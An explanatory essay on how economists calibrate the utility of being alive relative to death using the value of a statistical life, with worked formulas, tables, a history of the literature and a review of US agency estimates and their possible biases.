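# Calibrating the utility of being alive relative to death with the value of a statistical life

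## Why the utility of being dead matters once lives are at risk

Many public decisions trade money against the risk of death. A government that tightens an air-quality rule gives up some consumption so that fewer people die, while a society that adopts a productive but dangerous technology accepts a higher risk of death in exchange for more consumption. To model such decisions, economists need to measure how much better it is to be alive than dead, on the same scale as the benefit of a higher income. They usually add a constant to the wellbeing a person gets from each year of life. They choose the constant so that the model reproduces what people pay for small cuts in their own risk of dying, as measured by the value of a statistical life (VSL).

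The constant in a utility function is irrelevant in most of economics, but when survival is at stake, it can determine whether a gamble looks attractive or reckless.

### Flow utility, curvature and discounting

Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a person. Flow utility, written u(c), is the utility of one year of life at consumption c, the goods and services the person uses that year. Marginal utility, u′(c), is the extra utility from a little more consumption. It falls as consumption rises, so another $1,000 adds more utility for someone living on $10,000 a year than for someone living on $100,000.

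Curvature, γ, measures how fast marginal utility falls. In the form that most macroeconomists use, marginal utility equals c^(−γ). Doubling a person's consumption then halves marginal utility if γ is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if γ is 2. The flow utility that goes with this is

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), if γ is not 1

u(c) = ū + log c, if γ is 1

The constant ū is the intercept, so changing it shifts the whole curve up or down without changing its slope at any level of consumption.

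To value a whole life, economists add up flow utility over the years, usually with less weight on later ones. At a discount rate of 2 percent a year, a year of life ten years from now counts for about 82 percent as much as the present one. The chance of dying also reduces the weight on later years, because a person may not be alive to enjoy them. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) uses a simple model with two constant risks in each period, a risk m that a person dies individually and a risk M that humanity dies out. The chance of dying in any period is then M + m − Mm, or roughly the sum of the two. A purely selfish person discounts the future at about that rate, and it doesn't matter to them how much of it comes from each risk.

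*The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (Hall and Jones, 2007) starts with the simplest case, a person with constant consumption, a constant death rate and no impatience. Expected lifetime utility is then flow utility multiplied by life expectancy. Each expected year of life adds the intercept of flow utility, ū, once more, so a policy that changes life expectancy changes how many times ū is counted.

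### Where the constant cancels and where it does not

If someone is certain to live another 40 years, her lifetime utility includes 40 intercepts however much she saves, so the intercept doesn't affect her decision about saving. It doesn't affect her decisions about gambles over money either, because she receives it whether she wins or loses. Only the part of utility that depends on consumption matters for these choices. The intercept does matter when she gambles with her life, because she receives it only if she survives.

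For example, if γ is 2 and consumption is measured relative to today's level, flow utility is ū − 1/c. Two people have the same consumption and curvature, but one has an intercept ū of 3 and the other an intercept of 7. Each can keep what they have, toss a coin that will either double or halve their consumption for good, or take a 10 percent chance of immediate death in exchange for doubled consumption if they live. Being dead has a utility of zero.

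| Option | Expected flow utility, ū = 3 | Expected flow utility, ū = 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep today's consumption | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| Coin toss: consumption doubles or halves | 1.75 | 5.75 |
| 10% chance of death, otherwise consumption doubles | 2.25 | 5.85 |

Both people turn down the coin toss by the same margin, 0.25, but the first accepts the deadly gamble and the second refuses it. The choice switches at an intercept of 5.5. Someone who had watched them save, invest and insure their belongings for decades could not have told them apart.

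The higher of these intercepts is realistic. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), a study of how much extinction risk is worth bearing for faster growth, uses this value for the average American when γ is 2.

### Setting death to zero

The zero for death in the table is a choice of scale, not an assumption about what death is like, as Rosen (1988) showed in *The Value of Changes in Life Expectancy*. Let a(c) be the utility of being alive with consumption c, M the utility of being dead, whatever that may be, and p the chance of survival. Expected utility is p·a(c) + (1 − p)·M. Subtracting M from both outcomes leaves p·[a(c) − M], which ranks every gamble as before. Flow utility in models of this kind is the difference a(c) − M.

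We can check this with the second person in the table. Suppose death scores 100 instead of 0, and every year of life also scores 100 more. Today's consumption then gives 106, and the deadly gamble gives 0.9 × 106.5 + 0.1 × 100 = 105.85, which is still 0.15 less. This is why Jones calls setting the utility of death to zero "a free normalization".

Setting the utility of death to zero is a free choice. Also leaving out the intercept in the utility of being alive restricts the distance between life and death, which amounts to a claim about how much people want to stay alive, and that claim can be wrong.

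Evidence on the gap between the utility of being alive and the utility of being dead has to come from choices that involve a risk of death. Rosen pointed out that ordinary data on spending and work cannot provide it, because the conditions for a person's best plan for consumption and leisure do not contain M. He used the extra wages that workers receive in dangerous jobs instead. His derivation assumes a person without heirs or altruism, so the gap is the value of life to the person living it. A family's grief, or the comfort of leaving them money, would need separate treatment.

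### Why curvature above one needs a positive intercept

When γ is greater than 1, the term c^(1−γ)/(1−γ) is negative at every level of consumption. With γ at 2, it is −1/c, which is −1 at today's consumption, −0.1 at ten times today's and −0.001 at a thousand times. It approaches zero as consumption grows but never reaches it. If death has a utility of zero and the utility function has no intercept, being dead has a higher utility than being alive at any level of consumption.

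With no intercept, the expected utility of the deadly gamble rises with the chance of death. Keeping today's consumption gives −1, while doubling it gives −0.45 with a 10 percent chance of death, −0.25 with a 50 percent chance, and 0 with certain death. In the lifetime version, where flow utility is multiplied by life expectancy, each added year lowers utility, so a planner who maximised utility would spend money to shorten lives.

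A sufficiently large positive intercept, ū, makes flow utility positive over the range of consumption that matters. With γ above 1, ū is also an upper bound that flow utility approaches as consumption rises.

Logarithmic utility has a milder version of the same problem. The logarithm of consumption can be positive or negative depending on the unit. An American consuming $40,000 a year has a log consumption of about 10.6 if the unit is a dollar and about −0.9 if the unit is $100,000. Without an intercept to offset the change of unit, the choice of unit would determine whether life counted as worth living.

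When γ is below 1, the consumption term is positive, so being alive has higher utility than being dead without any additional term. But this rigidly links the value of life to the curvature of the utility function, a restriction that shaped the early literature.

### The value of a statistical life

Economists fix the intercept using evidence that is mostly about very small risks. Suppose 10,000 people each have a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying next year from some hazard, and each would pay up to $1,000 to eliminate it. On average, the hazard would kill one of them, so together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. That amount is their VSL. *Valuing Life*, a textbook chapter that works through a group of this size, shows that dividing one person's payment by the size of their risk reduction gives the same result, which here means dividing $1,000 by 0.0001.

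VSL is a price per unit that people reveal when they buy a very small reduction in risk. A VSL of $10 million does not mean that anyone in the group has offered to die for that sum. Usher (1973), in *An Imputation to the Measure of Economic Growth*, compared the figure to the price of butter. A price of 25 cents a pound does not mean that anyone would pay $20,000 to eat 40 tons of it.

What connects this price to the intercept is the theory of expected utility, in which people weight each outcome by its probability. The badness of a 1-in-10,000 risk of death is then one ten-thousandth of the badness of death, as *How to value a person's life* puts it. So a person facing that risk stands to lose one ten-thousandth of the utility in the rest of her life. Paying to remove it costs her the payment times her marginal utility. At the most she would pay, the two are equal, and rearranging gives

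VSL = utility of the remaining lifetime ÷ marginal utility of consumption

VSL is therefore the utility gap between life and death, converted into money. If the curvature and the other inputs are known, the intercept is the only unknown. The argument depends on the risk being small, because a payment large enough to change how the person lives would also change her marginal utility, and many people would accept no sum in return for certain death.

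### From Schelling to Hall and Jones

*The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)* (Banzhaf, 2013) traces the idea of pricing risks rather than lives to the RAND Corporation, the research organisation that advised the US Air Force. In 1950 RAND completed a study of how best to mount a nuclear strike on the Soviet Union. Its analysts compared more than 400,000 combinations of bombs and bombers, and recommended sending large numbers of cheap, vulnerable propeller planes, many of them unarmed decoys. Their calculation gave no weight to the lives of the crews. Air Force commanders, many of them former pilots, were furious, and RAND's economists began to work on how to account for things that have no market price.

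The economist Thomas Schelling coined the term "value of a statistical life" in a 1968 essay, "The Life You Save May Be Your Own". He asked what people will pay for a slightly lower risk of death, rather than what a particular person's life is worth. Banzhaf illustrates this with a city of a million people where cleaner air cuts each resident's risk of death by 1 in 500,000. The policy saves two lives on average, but each resident only has to decide what a very small reduction in risk is worth.

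Usher brought the idea into the measurement of economic growth. He separated what a person would pay to avoid a small chance of death from two questions that earlier writers had confused with it: how much life insurance a family needs, and whether other people would be richer or poorer without the person. Adding up lost earnings answers the insurance question, but using that sum as the value of life would give retired people's lives a value of zero.

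Usher's utility function had no intercept. Flow utility was consumption raised to a power β, with β no greater than 1, so curvature was 1 − β. The value of a life was yearly consumption times discounted life expectancy, divided by β. β therefore determined both how quickly people tire of extra consumption and how much they want to live. As curvature approaches 1, β approaches zero and the value of life goes to infinity, so curvature must be below 1 for the value of life to be finite. To match a value of life of about $150,000 in Canadian data, Usher needed a β of 0.45, 0.30 or 0.25, depending on the discount rate, which put curvature between 0.55 and 0.75. He conceded that his formula put no value on longevity apart from the consumption it allows.

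Rosen's 1988 article made the level of utility explicit by keeping the utility of death in the algebra, which made it possible to treat the gap between life and death as a separate parameter. Becker, Philipson and Soares (2003) did this in *The Quantity and Quality of Life and the Evolution of World Inequality*, which put a money value on gains in life expectancy in 49 countries. They took a curvature of 0.8 from studies of how people spread consumption over time, and set the constant in the utility function to fit evidence on the pay workers accept for risky jobs. The constant came out at −14.97, so it can correct a utility function that overvalues life as well as one that undervalues it.

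Hall and Jones wanted to explain why rich countries spend a growing share of income on health. They observed that many earlier papers had kept curvature between zero and one because they left the constant out of the utility function. This fairly describes Usher, but Becker and colleagues included a constant and still kept curvature below one. With the constant included, Hall and Jones could take a curvature of 2 from research on saving, asset prices and labour supply, and fit the constant separately to a VSL of $3 million. Usher had used a single parameter, β, for both curvature and the utility of being alive relative to death.

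## Solving for the intercept from one value-of-life figure

Fitting the intercept takes four inputs: a VSL, the number of years a person has left, her yearly consumption and the curvature γ. The simplest version assumes that her consumption stays constant and that future years count as much as the present one. The value of a year of life is then the VSL divided by her remaining years, and the intercept is set so that the utility function gives the same ratio of that value to a year's consumption.

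### From a small risk to a year of life

Let V be the utility of the rest of a person's life, and m the most she would pay to remove a small extra risk ε of dying now. At that payment, the utility she gives up equals the expected utility she saves:

m·u′(c) = εV

VSL is the payment divided by the risk, so

VSL = m/ε = V/u′(c)

V is in units of utility and u′(c) is in utility per dollar, so V/u′(c) is in dollars. Doubling every utility number would double both V and u′(c) and leave the VSL unchanged.

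Andersson and Treich (2009), in *The Value of a Statistical Life*, derive a more general formula for people who already face some risk of death and may care about leaving money to others. Its numerator is the utility of being alive minus the utility of leaving a bequest. Its denominator is expected marginal utility, because money matters less to someone who may not live to spend it. For a person with no interest in bequests and a 99.8 percent chance of surviving the year, using expected marginal utility raises the VSL by only 0.2 percent. With a 50 percent chance of survival, it would double the VSL, but economists rarely study the choices of people in that much danger.

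With constant consumption and no discounting, V is flow utility multiplied by the number of years left, or L·u(c). Hall, Jones and Klenow (2020), in *Trading Off Consumption and COVID-19 Deaths*, use the same simplification to work out how much consumption a society would give up to avoid the deaths from a pandemic. Dividing the VSL by L gives the value of a life-year, u(c)/u′(c). Dividing again by a year's consumption gives the life-year ratio:

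v = u(c)/(u′(c)c)

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones starts from a VSL of $10 million for a 40-year-old American with 40 years left to live, though that figure is open to dispute. Each year is then worth $250,000. Dividing by consumption per person, about $40,000, gives a v of 6.25, which Jones rounds to 6.

### Why a year of life is worth more than a year's consumption

A person who consumes $40,000 a year can value the year at six times that sum because of consumer surplus, the difference between what a purchase is worth to the buyer and what she pays for it. The denominator of v, u′(c)c, is her consumption multiplied by the marginal utility of her last dollar. That dollar might go toward a slightly better phone, while her first few thousand buy food and shelter that she would pay far more for if she had to. The numerator, flow utility u(c), includes the full worth of every dollar to her. It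 also includes the intercept, which covers whatever makes being alive good apart from consumption. If utility were proportional to consumption, every dollar would be worth the same to her and v would be 1.

A v of 6 therefore divides into one part consumption and five parts surplus. Only the surplus counts for someone who has no earnings and lives off a fixed stock of wealth, a case Rosen considered. An extra year of life gives her another year of utility, but she has to fund it by consuming less in all her other years. If she consumes $40,000 a year and v is 6, the extra year is worth $200,000 to her instead of $240,000. This also means she would pay to reduce her risk of death only if v were above 1.

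In *The Value of Health and Longevity*, Murphy and Topel (2006) cover both cases with one formula. They value a life-year at u(c)/u′(c) − c + y, where y is the person's income that year. If she earns nothing, the formula gives Rosen's surplus. If she earns exactly what she consumes each year, as the simple calibration assumes, the last two terms cancel and only u(c)/u′(c) remains.

### The formula for the intercept

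Since marginal utility is c^(−γ), u′(c)c is c^(1−γ). Dividing flow utility by this gives the life-year ratio at any level of consumption:

v(c) = ūc^(γ−1) + 1/(1−γ), if γ is not 1

v(c) = ū + log c, if γ is 1

Multiplying the upper line by c gives the value of a life-year in money, which is the form in which Hall and Jones state it. Solving for the intercept instead gives

ū = [v + 1/(γ−1)]·c^(1−γ), if γ is not 1

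ū = v − log c, if γ is 1

These become much simpler if today's consumption is the unit, so that c is 1. Any power of 1 is 1 and the logarithm of 1 is zero. The intercept is then v + 1/(γ−1), or just v in the logarithmic case. With Jones's v of 6, the results are:

| Curvature γ | Intercept ū | Flow utility today | At twice today's consumption | At ten times today's consumption | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
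| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6.693 | 8.303 | none |
| 2 | 6 + 1 = 7 | 6 | 6.500 | 6.900 | 7 |
| 3 | 6 + 1/2 = 6.5 | 6 | 6.375 | 6.495 | 6.5 |

Flow utility today is 6 in every row. Marginal utility is 1 when consumption is 1, whatever the curvature, so flow utility equals v. The rows differ only in how flow utility changes as consumption moves away from today's level.

When γ is above 1, the intercept ū is the upper limit of flow utility, because the consumption term is negative and approaches zero as consumption rises. With γ at 2, an American with average consumption has six-sevenths of the maximum flow utility, so infinite consumption would raise her current flow utility by only one-sixth. With γ at 3, it would raise it by one-twelfth. Jones applies this to a singularity, a scenario in which AI makes consumption infinite, and finds that flow utility rises only to ū.

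Logarithmic utility is unbounded but grows slowly with consumption. Raising flow utility from 6 to 7 takes 2.7 times today's consumption, and doubling it from 6 to 12 takes about 400 times.

A higher VSL raises the intercept, but the gap between today's flow utility and the ceiling stays at 1/(γ−1) in these units. If v were 12 instead of 6, the intercept for γ at 2 would be 13. Infinite consumption would still add 1 unit of utility, but that would now be a twelfth of what the person already had. A higher intercept therefore makes extra consumption less valuable relative to the life someone would risk to get it.

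### The same intercept in dollars

The intercept of 7 is correct only if consumption is measured relative to today's level, so that c is 1. If consumption is in dollars, c is 40,000 and c^(1−γ) is no longer 1. With γ at 2, the intercept becomes 7/40,000, or 0.000175. Flow utility is then 7/40,000 − 1/40,000, or 6/40,000. Dividing this by u′(c)c, also 1/40,000, gives a v of 6, as before.

| Curvature γ | Intercept with today's consumption as the unit | Intercept with consumption in dollars |
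|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | −4.60 |
| 2 | 7 | 0.000175 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 0.0000000041 |

Both columns describe people who value a year of life at six years' consumption. In the logarithmic case, switching to dollars subtracts the logarithm of 40,000, about 10.6, from the intercept, which changes its sign. For any other curvature, a change of unit multiplies the intercept by a positive number, so it can greatly change the intercept's size but not its sign.

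Mixing the two units ruins the calibration. Putting the 7 from the first column into a model with consumption in dollars gives a v of 7 × 40,000 − 1, or 279,999, which makes each year of life worth $11.2 billion and the VSL $448 billion. The opposite mistake, using an intercept of 0.000175 with today's consumption set to 1, gives a flow utility of almost exactly −1, which implies that everyone with average consumption would be better off dead.

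Errors of this size are easy to spot, but inflation can cause smaller ones. Suppose prices and incomes both rise by 20 percent, so that average consumption goes from $40,000 to $48,000 and nobody is better off. With γ at 2 and the intercept still at 7/40,000, v rises from 6 to 7.4. The modeller has to measure consumption in constant prices, or recalculate the intercept each time the price level changes.

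### Comparing calibrations between papers

Because the intercept depends on the unit and the curvature, its size reveals little about how much a paper values life. Hall and Jones, who call it b, fitted it to the value of life of Americans aged 35 to 39 in the year 2000. They repeated the exercise with several curvatures and VSLs:

| Curvature γ | VSL | Intercept b |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $3 million | 26.00 |
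| 2 | $4 million | 34.35 |
| 2 | $5 million | 42.70 |
| 2.5 | $3 million | 22.12 |
| 1.5 | $3 million | 30.53 |
| 1.01 | $3 million | 131.87 |

Within the top three rows, the intercept is a good guide to the value of life because only the VSL changes. Each extra $1 million of VSL adds 8.35 to b, since the formula is linear in the VSL.

The other rows all use a VSL of $3 million, yet b ranges from 22.12 to 131.87. The highest value, at a curvature γ of 1.01, comes from the term 1/(γ−1), which equals 100. The consumption term in the utility function is then about −100 if consumption is 1, and about −90 if consumption is 40,000. Most of the 131.87 cancels this negative number. Jones's inputs would give an intercept of 106 at the same curvature, compared with 6 for logarithmic utility, although the two utility functions lead to almost the same choices.

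Adding another term to the utility function has a similar effect. When Hall and Jones let health improve the quality of life as well as its length, they had to raise b from 26.00 to 66.27 to keep the VSL at $3 million.

For a curvature of 2, Hall and Jones's intercept of 26 is almost four times Jones's 7, even though their VSL was less than a third of his. Part of the reason is probably that Hall and Jones use five-year periods, so the remaining life of someone in their late thirties is a sum of about eight flow utilities, compared with forty in the simple calibration. Each of the eight has to be larger to reach a given total. Hall and Jones also discount the future and let consumption grow, and both assumptions affect b.

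The life-year ratio avoids these problems because v is one sum of money divided by another. For a rough comparison, $3 million spread over 40 years is $75,000 a year. Hall and colleagues put consumption per person at $31,000 in 2006, and it was somewhat lower in 2000, so v in 2000 was around 2.5 or a little more. This is less than Jones's 6, as expected with a lower VSL.

Because v doesn't depend on the price level, economists can carry it from one year to another. Hall and colleagues took a VSL of $7.4 million in 2006 dollars from the US Environmental Protection Agency. They divided it by 40 years to get $185,000, then divided that by consumption of $31,000 to get a v of 6. Multiplying v by consumption when they were writing, $45,000, put a year of life at $270,000 and a whole life at $10.8 million. An intercept in 2006 dollars would have needed converting first. Holding v constant assumes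 that the value of life has grown in proportion to consumption.

v depends on the consumption figure as well as on the value of life. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, keeps the VSL of $10 million but uses consumption of $56,000 per person, which makes the average American's remaining life worth about 180 years of consumption. Spreading this value evenly over 40 years gives a v of 4.5, for which the simple formula with γ at 2 would give an intercept of 5.5 instead of 7.

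The ratio of the value of a year of life to consumption also depends on what a paper counts as consumption. Murphy and Topel include the value of leisure, so a 50-year-old man who earns $60,000 has a full consumption of $120,000. They estimate that a year of his life is worth $373,000, which is 3.1 times his full consumption and 6.2 times his earnings.

### Checking that the model gives back the VSL

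Calculating the VSL from the intercept is a quick way to find mistakes. With γ at 2, an intercept of 7 and today's consumption as the unit, flow utility is 6 and 40 years of life have a utility of 240. Marginal utility is 1, so the VSL is 240 years of consumption, or $9.6 million at $40,000 a year. This is $400,000 short of $10 million because v was rounded down from 6.25 to 6. An intercept of 7.25 gives exactly $10 million.

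The answer should be the same in dollars. Flow utility is 6/40,000, which adds up to 0.006 over 40 years. Marginal utility is 1/40,000², or 0.000000000625. Dividing the 40-year total by marginal utility gives $9.6 million again.

Another way to check the model is to calculate what the person would pay to remove a risk, but the risk has to be very small. Removing a 1-in-a-million risk is worth 0.00024 units of utility to her. If she pays out of this year's consumption, she would give up $9.60, which implies a VSL of $9.6 million. For a 1-in-10,000 risk she would pay $937.50, and the implied VSL falls to $9.4 million, because each dollar she gives up lowers her utility slightly more than the last. For a 1-in-100 risk she would give up about $28,200 of her $40,000. Dividing that payment by the risk gives only $2.8 million, even though the utility function is the same.

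## Choosing the value of a statistical life and the consumption figure

A model can reproduce the VSL it was calibrated to exactly and still be wrong because that VSL was wrong. With 40 years of life left and consumption of $40,000, each extra $1.6 million of VSL raises the life-year ratio v by 1, and also raises the intercept ū by 1 if today's consumption is the unit. Published VSL estimates for the United States differ by many times $1.6 million. The choice of consumption figure also matters.

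### Wage premiums for dangerous jobs

Viscusi points out in *Best Estimate Selection Bias in the Value of a Statistical Life* that most of the evidence behind American VSLs comes from wages. If two jobs differ only in their risk of death, the more dangerous one has to pay more to attract workers.

Suppose a job pays $50,000 and kills 3 in 100,000 workers a year. A similar job kills 4 in 100,000 and pays 0.2 percent more, or $50,100. Workers who choose the second job accept $100 for an extra 1-in-100,000 risk of death. Dividing $100 by 0.00001 gives a VSL of $10 million.

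Real jobs differ in many other ways, so economists use regressions to compare the pay of thousands of workers while holding other characteristics constant. The OECD's *Theory and methods of mortality risk valuation* describes an Australian study by Reynolds, Nahm and MacMillan, which controlled for education, experience, union membership, workplace size and location, among other things. The wage premium for a unit of extra risk was between 0.13 and 0.44 percent, depending on the model, implying a VSL of 9.7 million to 34.9 million Australian dollars.

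Several errors make wage-based VSLs too low. Researchers usually know the death rate for a worker's industry or occupation, not for her particular job, and this imprecision tends to weaken the measured link between danger and pay. Highly capable workers can also get jobs that are safer and better paid. If the regression doesn't fully account for their ability, it understates the extra pay a given worker would get for a more dangerous job.

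Other errors make the VSL too high. Dangerous jobs are often dirty and exhausting, and cause many nonfatal injuries. If the regression leaves these out, it attributes the extra pay for them to the risk of death. The method also covers only people with jobs, and mainly measures how they value the risk of dying in a sudden accident rather than from a slow disease.

### Safety purchases and surveys

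People also pay for safety when they buy bicycle helmets, smoke alarms and safer cars. Economists assume that they keep buying until the last bit of safety is worth what it costs. These purchases reveal the preferences of retired people and others outside the labour market. But a safer car may also be more comfortable, and attributing its whole extra price to safety makes the VSL too high. Prices can also give a VSL that is too low, because someone who buys a $50 smoke alarm might have been willing to pay $500.

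House prices give much lower values than wages do. The OECD guide cites research by Bishop and colleagues on older Americans, who can reduce their risk of death by living in a healthier place. For a 67-year-old, cutting the yearly risk by 0.1 percentage points cost less than $3,453, which implies a VSL below about $3.5 million. But few buyers know how much a neighbourhood affects their chance of dying, so house prices may only partly reflect the difference, and safety may be cheap even if people value it highly.

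Surveys avoid some of these problems by telling people the size of the risk. In contingent valuation, researchers ask people what they would pay for a given reduction in risk, or whether they would vote for a policy at a given cost. In choice experiments, people pick between several options with different risks and prices. Either method can cover the whole adult population and ask about a specific cause of death, such as air pollution. The main weakness is that the payment is hypothetical, so people may name sums they would never pay.

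Small probabilities also confuse people. If someone would pay $500 to cut her risk of death by either 1 in 10,000 or 3 in 10,000, her VSL is $5 million by the first answer and $1.7 million by the second. Alolayan and colleagues surveyed people in Kuwait about reductions of these two sizes and checked whether they would pay nearly three times as much for the larger one. They estimated a VSL of $18 million to $32 million, two to three times the values in use in the United States, and attributed the gap mainly to Kuwaitis' higher net incomes.

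### The official US figures

The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) sets a VSL of $13.7 million for 2024. The department has since added a VSL of $14.2 million for 2025. It calculates both by adjusting a 2012 value of $9.1 million for inflation and real income growth, so the increase since 2012 doesn't reflect new research on how much people value safety.

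The Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA's) *Mortality Risk Valuation Estimates* (2024) recommends a lower figure of $10.7 million in 2022 dollars, compared with the Department of Transportation's $12.5 million for 2022. The EPA's figure is the mean of a distribution that the agency fitted to 26 estimates from studies published between 1974 and 1991. Twenty-one of the estimates come from wages and five from surveys.

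The 26 estimates range from $1.34 million to $30.23 million. Two of them, $5.60 million and $16.35 million, come from one study by Moore and Viscusi. The EPA acknowledges that the wage estimates may contain considerable measurement error and the studies may reflect outdated preferences about risk and income. Resources for the Future's *Rethinking the Value of a Statistical Life* notes that the agency has adjusted its figure for inflation and income growth but has not updated it with new research since 1997. The figure is $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, the value Hall and colleagues used. EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a web page last updated in January 2026, still recommends this figure.

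But that same month, the agency stopped applying a VSL to some of the most important benefits of its rules. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026) dates the change to January 12, when the EPA published a rule on pollution from combustion turbines. In the accompanying *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026), the agency put no dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, arguing that its earlier estimates had given the public a false sense of precision. According to Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026), the EPA said it still considers health effects and will value them in dollars again once its updated models meet "rigorous" standards.

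Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, object that the agency still puts a dollar figure on the costs to industry, even though those are also uncertain. The turbine analysis gives only six lines to that uncertainty. Hubbell and Krupnick add that preventing deaths from fine particles and ozone has accounted for most of the benefits of all federal regulations for decades, so leaving out those benefits favours weaker rules.

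The dispute matters a great deal for air pollution policy, but much less for fitting ū. The EPA's stated reason is that it lacks confidence in its modelling of pollution's effects, and it has offered no new evidence on what people would pay for a lower risk of death.

### What newer studies find

The OECD's *Meta-analysis method and preliminary unadjusted VSL estimates* pools more recent evidence, with 2,449 estimates from 156 studies, nearly all from 2009 onwards. The 38 American studies give an average VSL of $7.2 million in 2022 dollars, with a 95 percent confidence interval from $5.4 million to $8.9 million. The OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* adjusts this to $8.5 million to match average American income in 2022. That is about a fifth below the EPA's figure for the same year and a third below the Department of Transportation's. Jones's $10 million lies between the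 OECD's figure and the EPA's.

The confidence interval does not account for errors that many studies share. One such error could be publication bias, which arises if researchers and journals are less likely to publish low or negative VSLs. Statisticians look for it by comparing precise studies with imprecise ones. If the imprecise studies report much higher values, other imprecise studies that found low values may be missing from the literature.

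The OECD cites one analysis in which correcting for publication bias cut the average wage-based VSL by 70 to 80 percent, and another in which it cut the average survey-based VSL by 90 percent. The wage correction would reduce a VSL of $10 million to between $2 million and $3 million. At $40,000 of consumption, v would then fall from 6.25 to between 1.25 and 1.9.

The OECD does not apply these corrections, partly because the tests assume that the size of an estimate is unrelated to its precision. Results can also be lopsided for reasons other than selective reporting, such as survey methods that rule out a negative willingness to pay, which are common. Viscusi notes that analysts often pick a "best" estimate from each study, which may also introduce bias. These points cast doubt on the size of the corrections, but missing low estimates would still make the average too high, so it makes sense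 to test a model with a VSL well below the official ones.

### Objections to the wage evidence

Payson, Dwyer and Payson (2026), in *The True Value of, the Value of a Statistical Life (VSL)*, argue that wage studies are biased in the other direction. Suppose a job becomes more dangerous, and workers would each need another $1,000 a year to make up for it. Employers respond to higher wages by hiring fewer people, so the wage might rise by only $500. A researcher who compares wages would find $500 and underestimate the compensation workers need. Payson and colleagues conclude that the wage gap measures this compensation accurately only if employers hire the same number of people whatever the wage.

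How much this matters depends on why some workers stay for $500. If they stay because they enjoy the work or have no other skills, the wage gap understates how much they dislike the danger. If they stay because they mind danger less than others do, $500 is accurate for the last worker who stays but too low for the average one. If all workers were alike and could easily change jobs, nobody would stay for less than the full $1,000, even if employers cut hiring sharply. The wage gap would then be accurate, so Payson and colleagues' condition is too strict.

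They also argue that some low-income workers are desperate enough to take dangerous jobs at low pay. This may help explain why some studies find that riskier jobs pay less, and it would make measured VSLs too low.

They also object that wage studies assume workers know the risks of their jobs, even though regulators pay epidemiologists and engineers to discover those risks. This is a serious problem for chemicals that cause cancer decades later, but less so for falls and vehicle crashes, which workers can see happen and which account for much of the wage evidence.

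Payson and colleagues also reject inferring the value of a whole life from choices about small risks, because it seems to imply that people would accept a high chance of death for a proportionally large payment. But Kniesner and Viscusi (2019), in *The Value of a Statistical Life*, define VSL as a local tradeoff rate, which only describes choices about small changes in risk. The calibrated utility function doesn't imply proportional payments either, since the payments it predicts rise less than proportionally with the risk.

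If wages fully compensate workers for danger, a safety rule that lowers both risk and wages leaves them no better off. That may be a good reason not to count the full VSL as a net gain to workers from such a rule, but it doesn't cast doubt on the calibration, which relies on workers being indifferent between a little more money and a little more safety.

Finally, Payson and colleagues argue that taking the median of widely different results creates an illusion of consensus. Hubbell and Krupnick answered a similar complaint from the EPA by pointing to five decades of research, repeated reviews by scientific panels, and the use of confidence intervals. Those reviews are somewhat reassuring, but long use of a number cannot rule out a bias that most of the studies share. A modeller can account for the disagreement by running the model with several VSLs.

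### What a VSL contains besides the value of living

The simple calibration treats the whole VSL as the value of the years a person would lose by dying. If people also have other reasons to pay for a lower risk of death, the calibration counts the extra payment as part of the value of being alive, and ū comes out too high.

One such reason is fear of how they might die. The EPA has considered a "cancer differential", an extra amount that people would pay to avoid dying of cancer rather than in an accident, because of the long illness and the dread. If $2 million of a $10 million VSL came from this fear, the remaining years would be worth only $8 million, and at $40,000 of consumption, v would be 5 instead of 6.25. Fear of a long illness probably plays a smaller part in wage-based VSLs, because most deaths at work are sudden.

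Concern for dependants can also push the VSL up. A parent may pay for safety so that her children don't grow up without her, which is a good reason to stay alive but not part of how good her life is for her. Surveys about public programmes may also pick up concern for strangers, since people often pay more when others benefit too. Savings or life insurance can lower the VSL, because a parent may pay less to avoid death if it would do her family less financial harm.

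Mistaken beliefs about risk can bias VSL estimates in either direction. In the wage example, workers accepted $100 for an extra 1-in-100,000 risk. If they believed the extra risk was 2 in 100,000, they were acting on a VSL of $5 million, but a researcher with the correct statistics would still calculate $10 million. If they believed the extra risk was half its true size, their own VSL would be $20 million.

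People who take dangerous jobs also tend to mind danger less than most, so employers can fill these jobs with a wage premium that may be too small to tempt an average person. A VSL estimated from their wages would then give a ū that is too low for the population as a whole.

| Influence on the measured VSL | Effect on ū |
|---|---|
| Fear of a painful or drawn-out death | Too high |
| Wish to be there for dependants | Too high |
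| Money left to family after death | Too low |
| People overestimate the risk | Too high |
| People underestimate the risk | Too low |
| Risk-tolerant people take dangerous jobs | Too low |
| Desperate workers accept low pay for danger | Too low |
| Survey answers exceed what people would really pay | Too high |
| Low estimates go unpublished | Too high |

The errors partly offset each other, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. How much each one matters depends on where the VSL comes from, because risk-tolerant workers affect wage studies and exaggerated answers affect only surveys.

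### Which consumption figure to use

With a VSL of $10 million, v is 6.25 if consumption is $40,000, as in one of Jones's papers, and about 4.5 if it is $56,000, as in the next. The $56,000 figure is US consumption per person in 2023. Using GDP per person instead, which Jones puts at about $85,000, would lower v to 2.9.

The consumption figure, c, should include everything that grows when consumption grows in the model, because the denominator of v, u′(c)c, is roughly a hundred times the value of a 1 percent rise in consumption. The household figure is correct if only household consumption grows, but if schools, policing and other government services also improve, c should include their value too. If those services are worth $12,000 per person, consumption would be $68,000 instead of $56,000, and v would be 3.7.

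Income and GDP are usually too broad because they include resources that people save or invest rather than use this year. Treating them as consumption makes v too low. Jones (2025) calibrates the value of life with actual consumption, even though GDP and consumption are the same in his model when nobody spends anything on reducing AI risk. Using actual GDP per person would have cut the value of a remaining life from about 180 years of consumption to 118.

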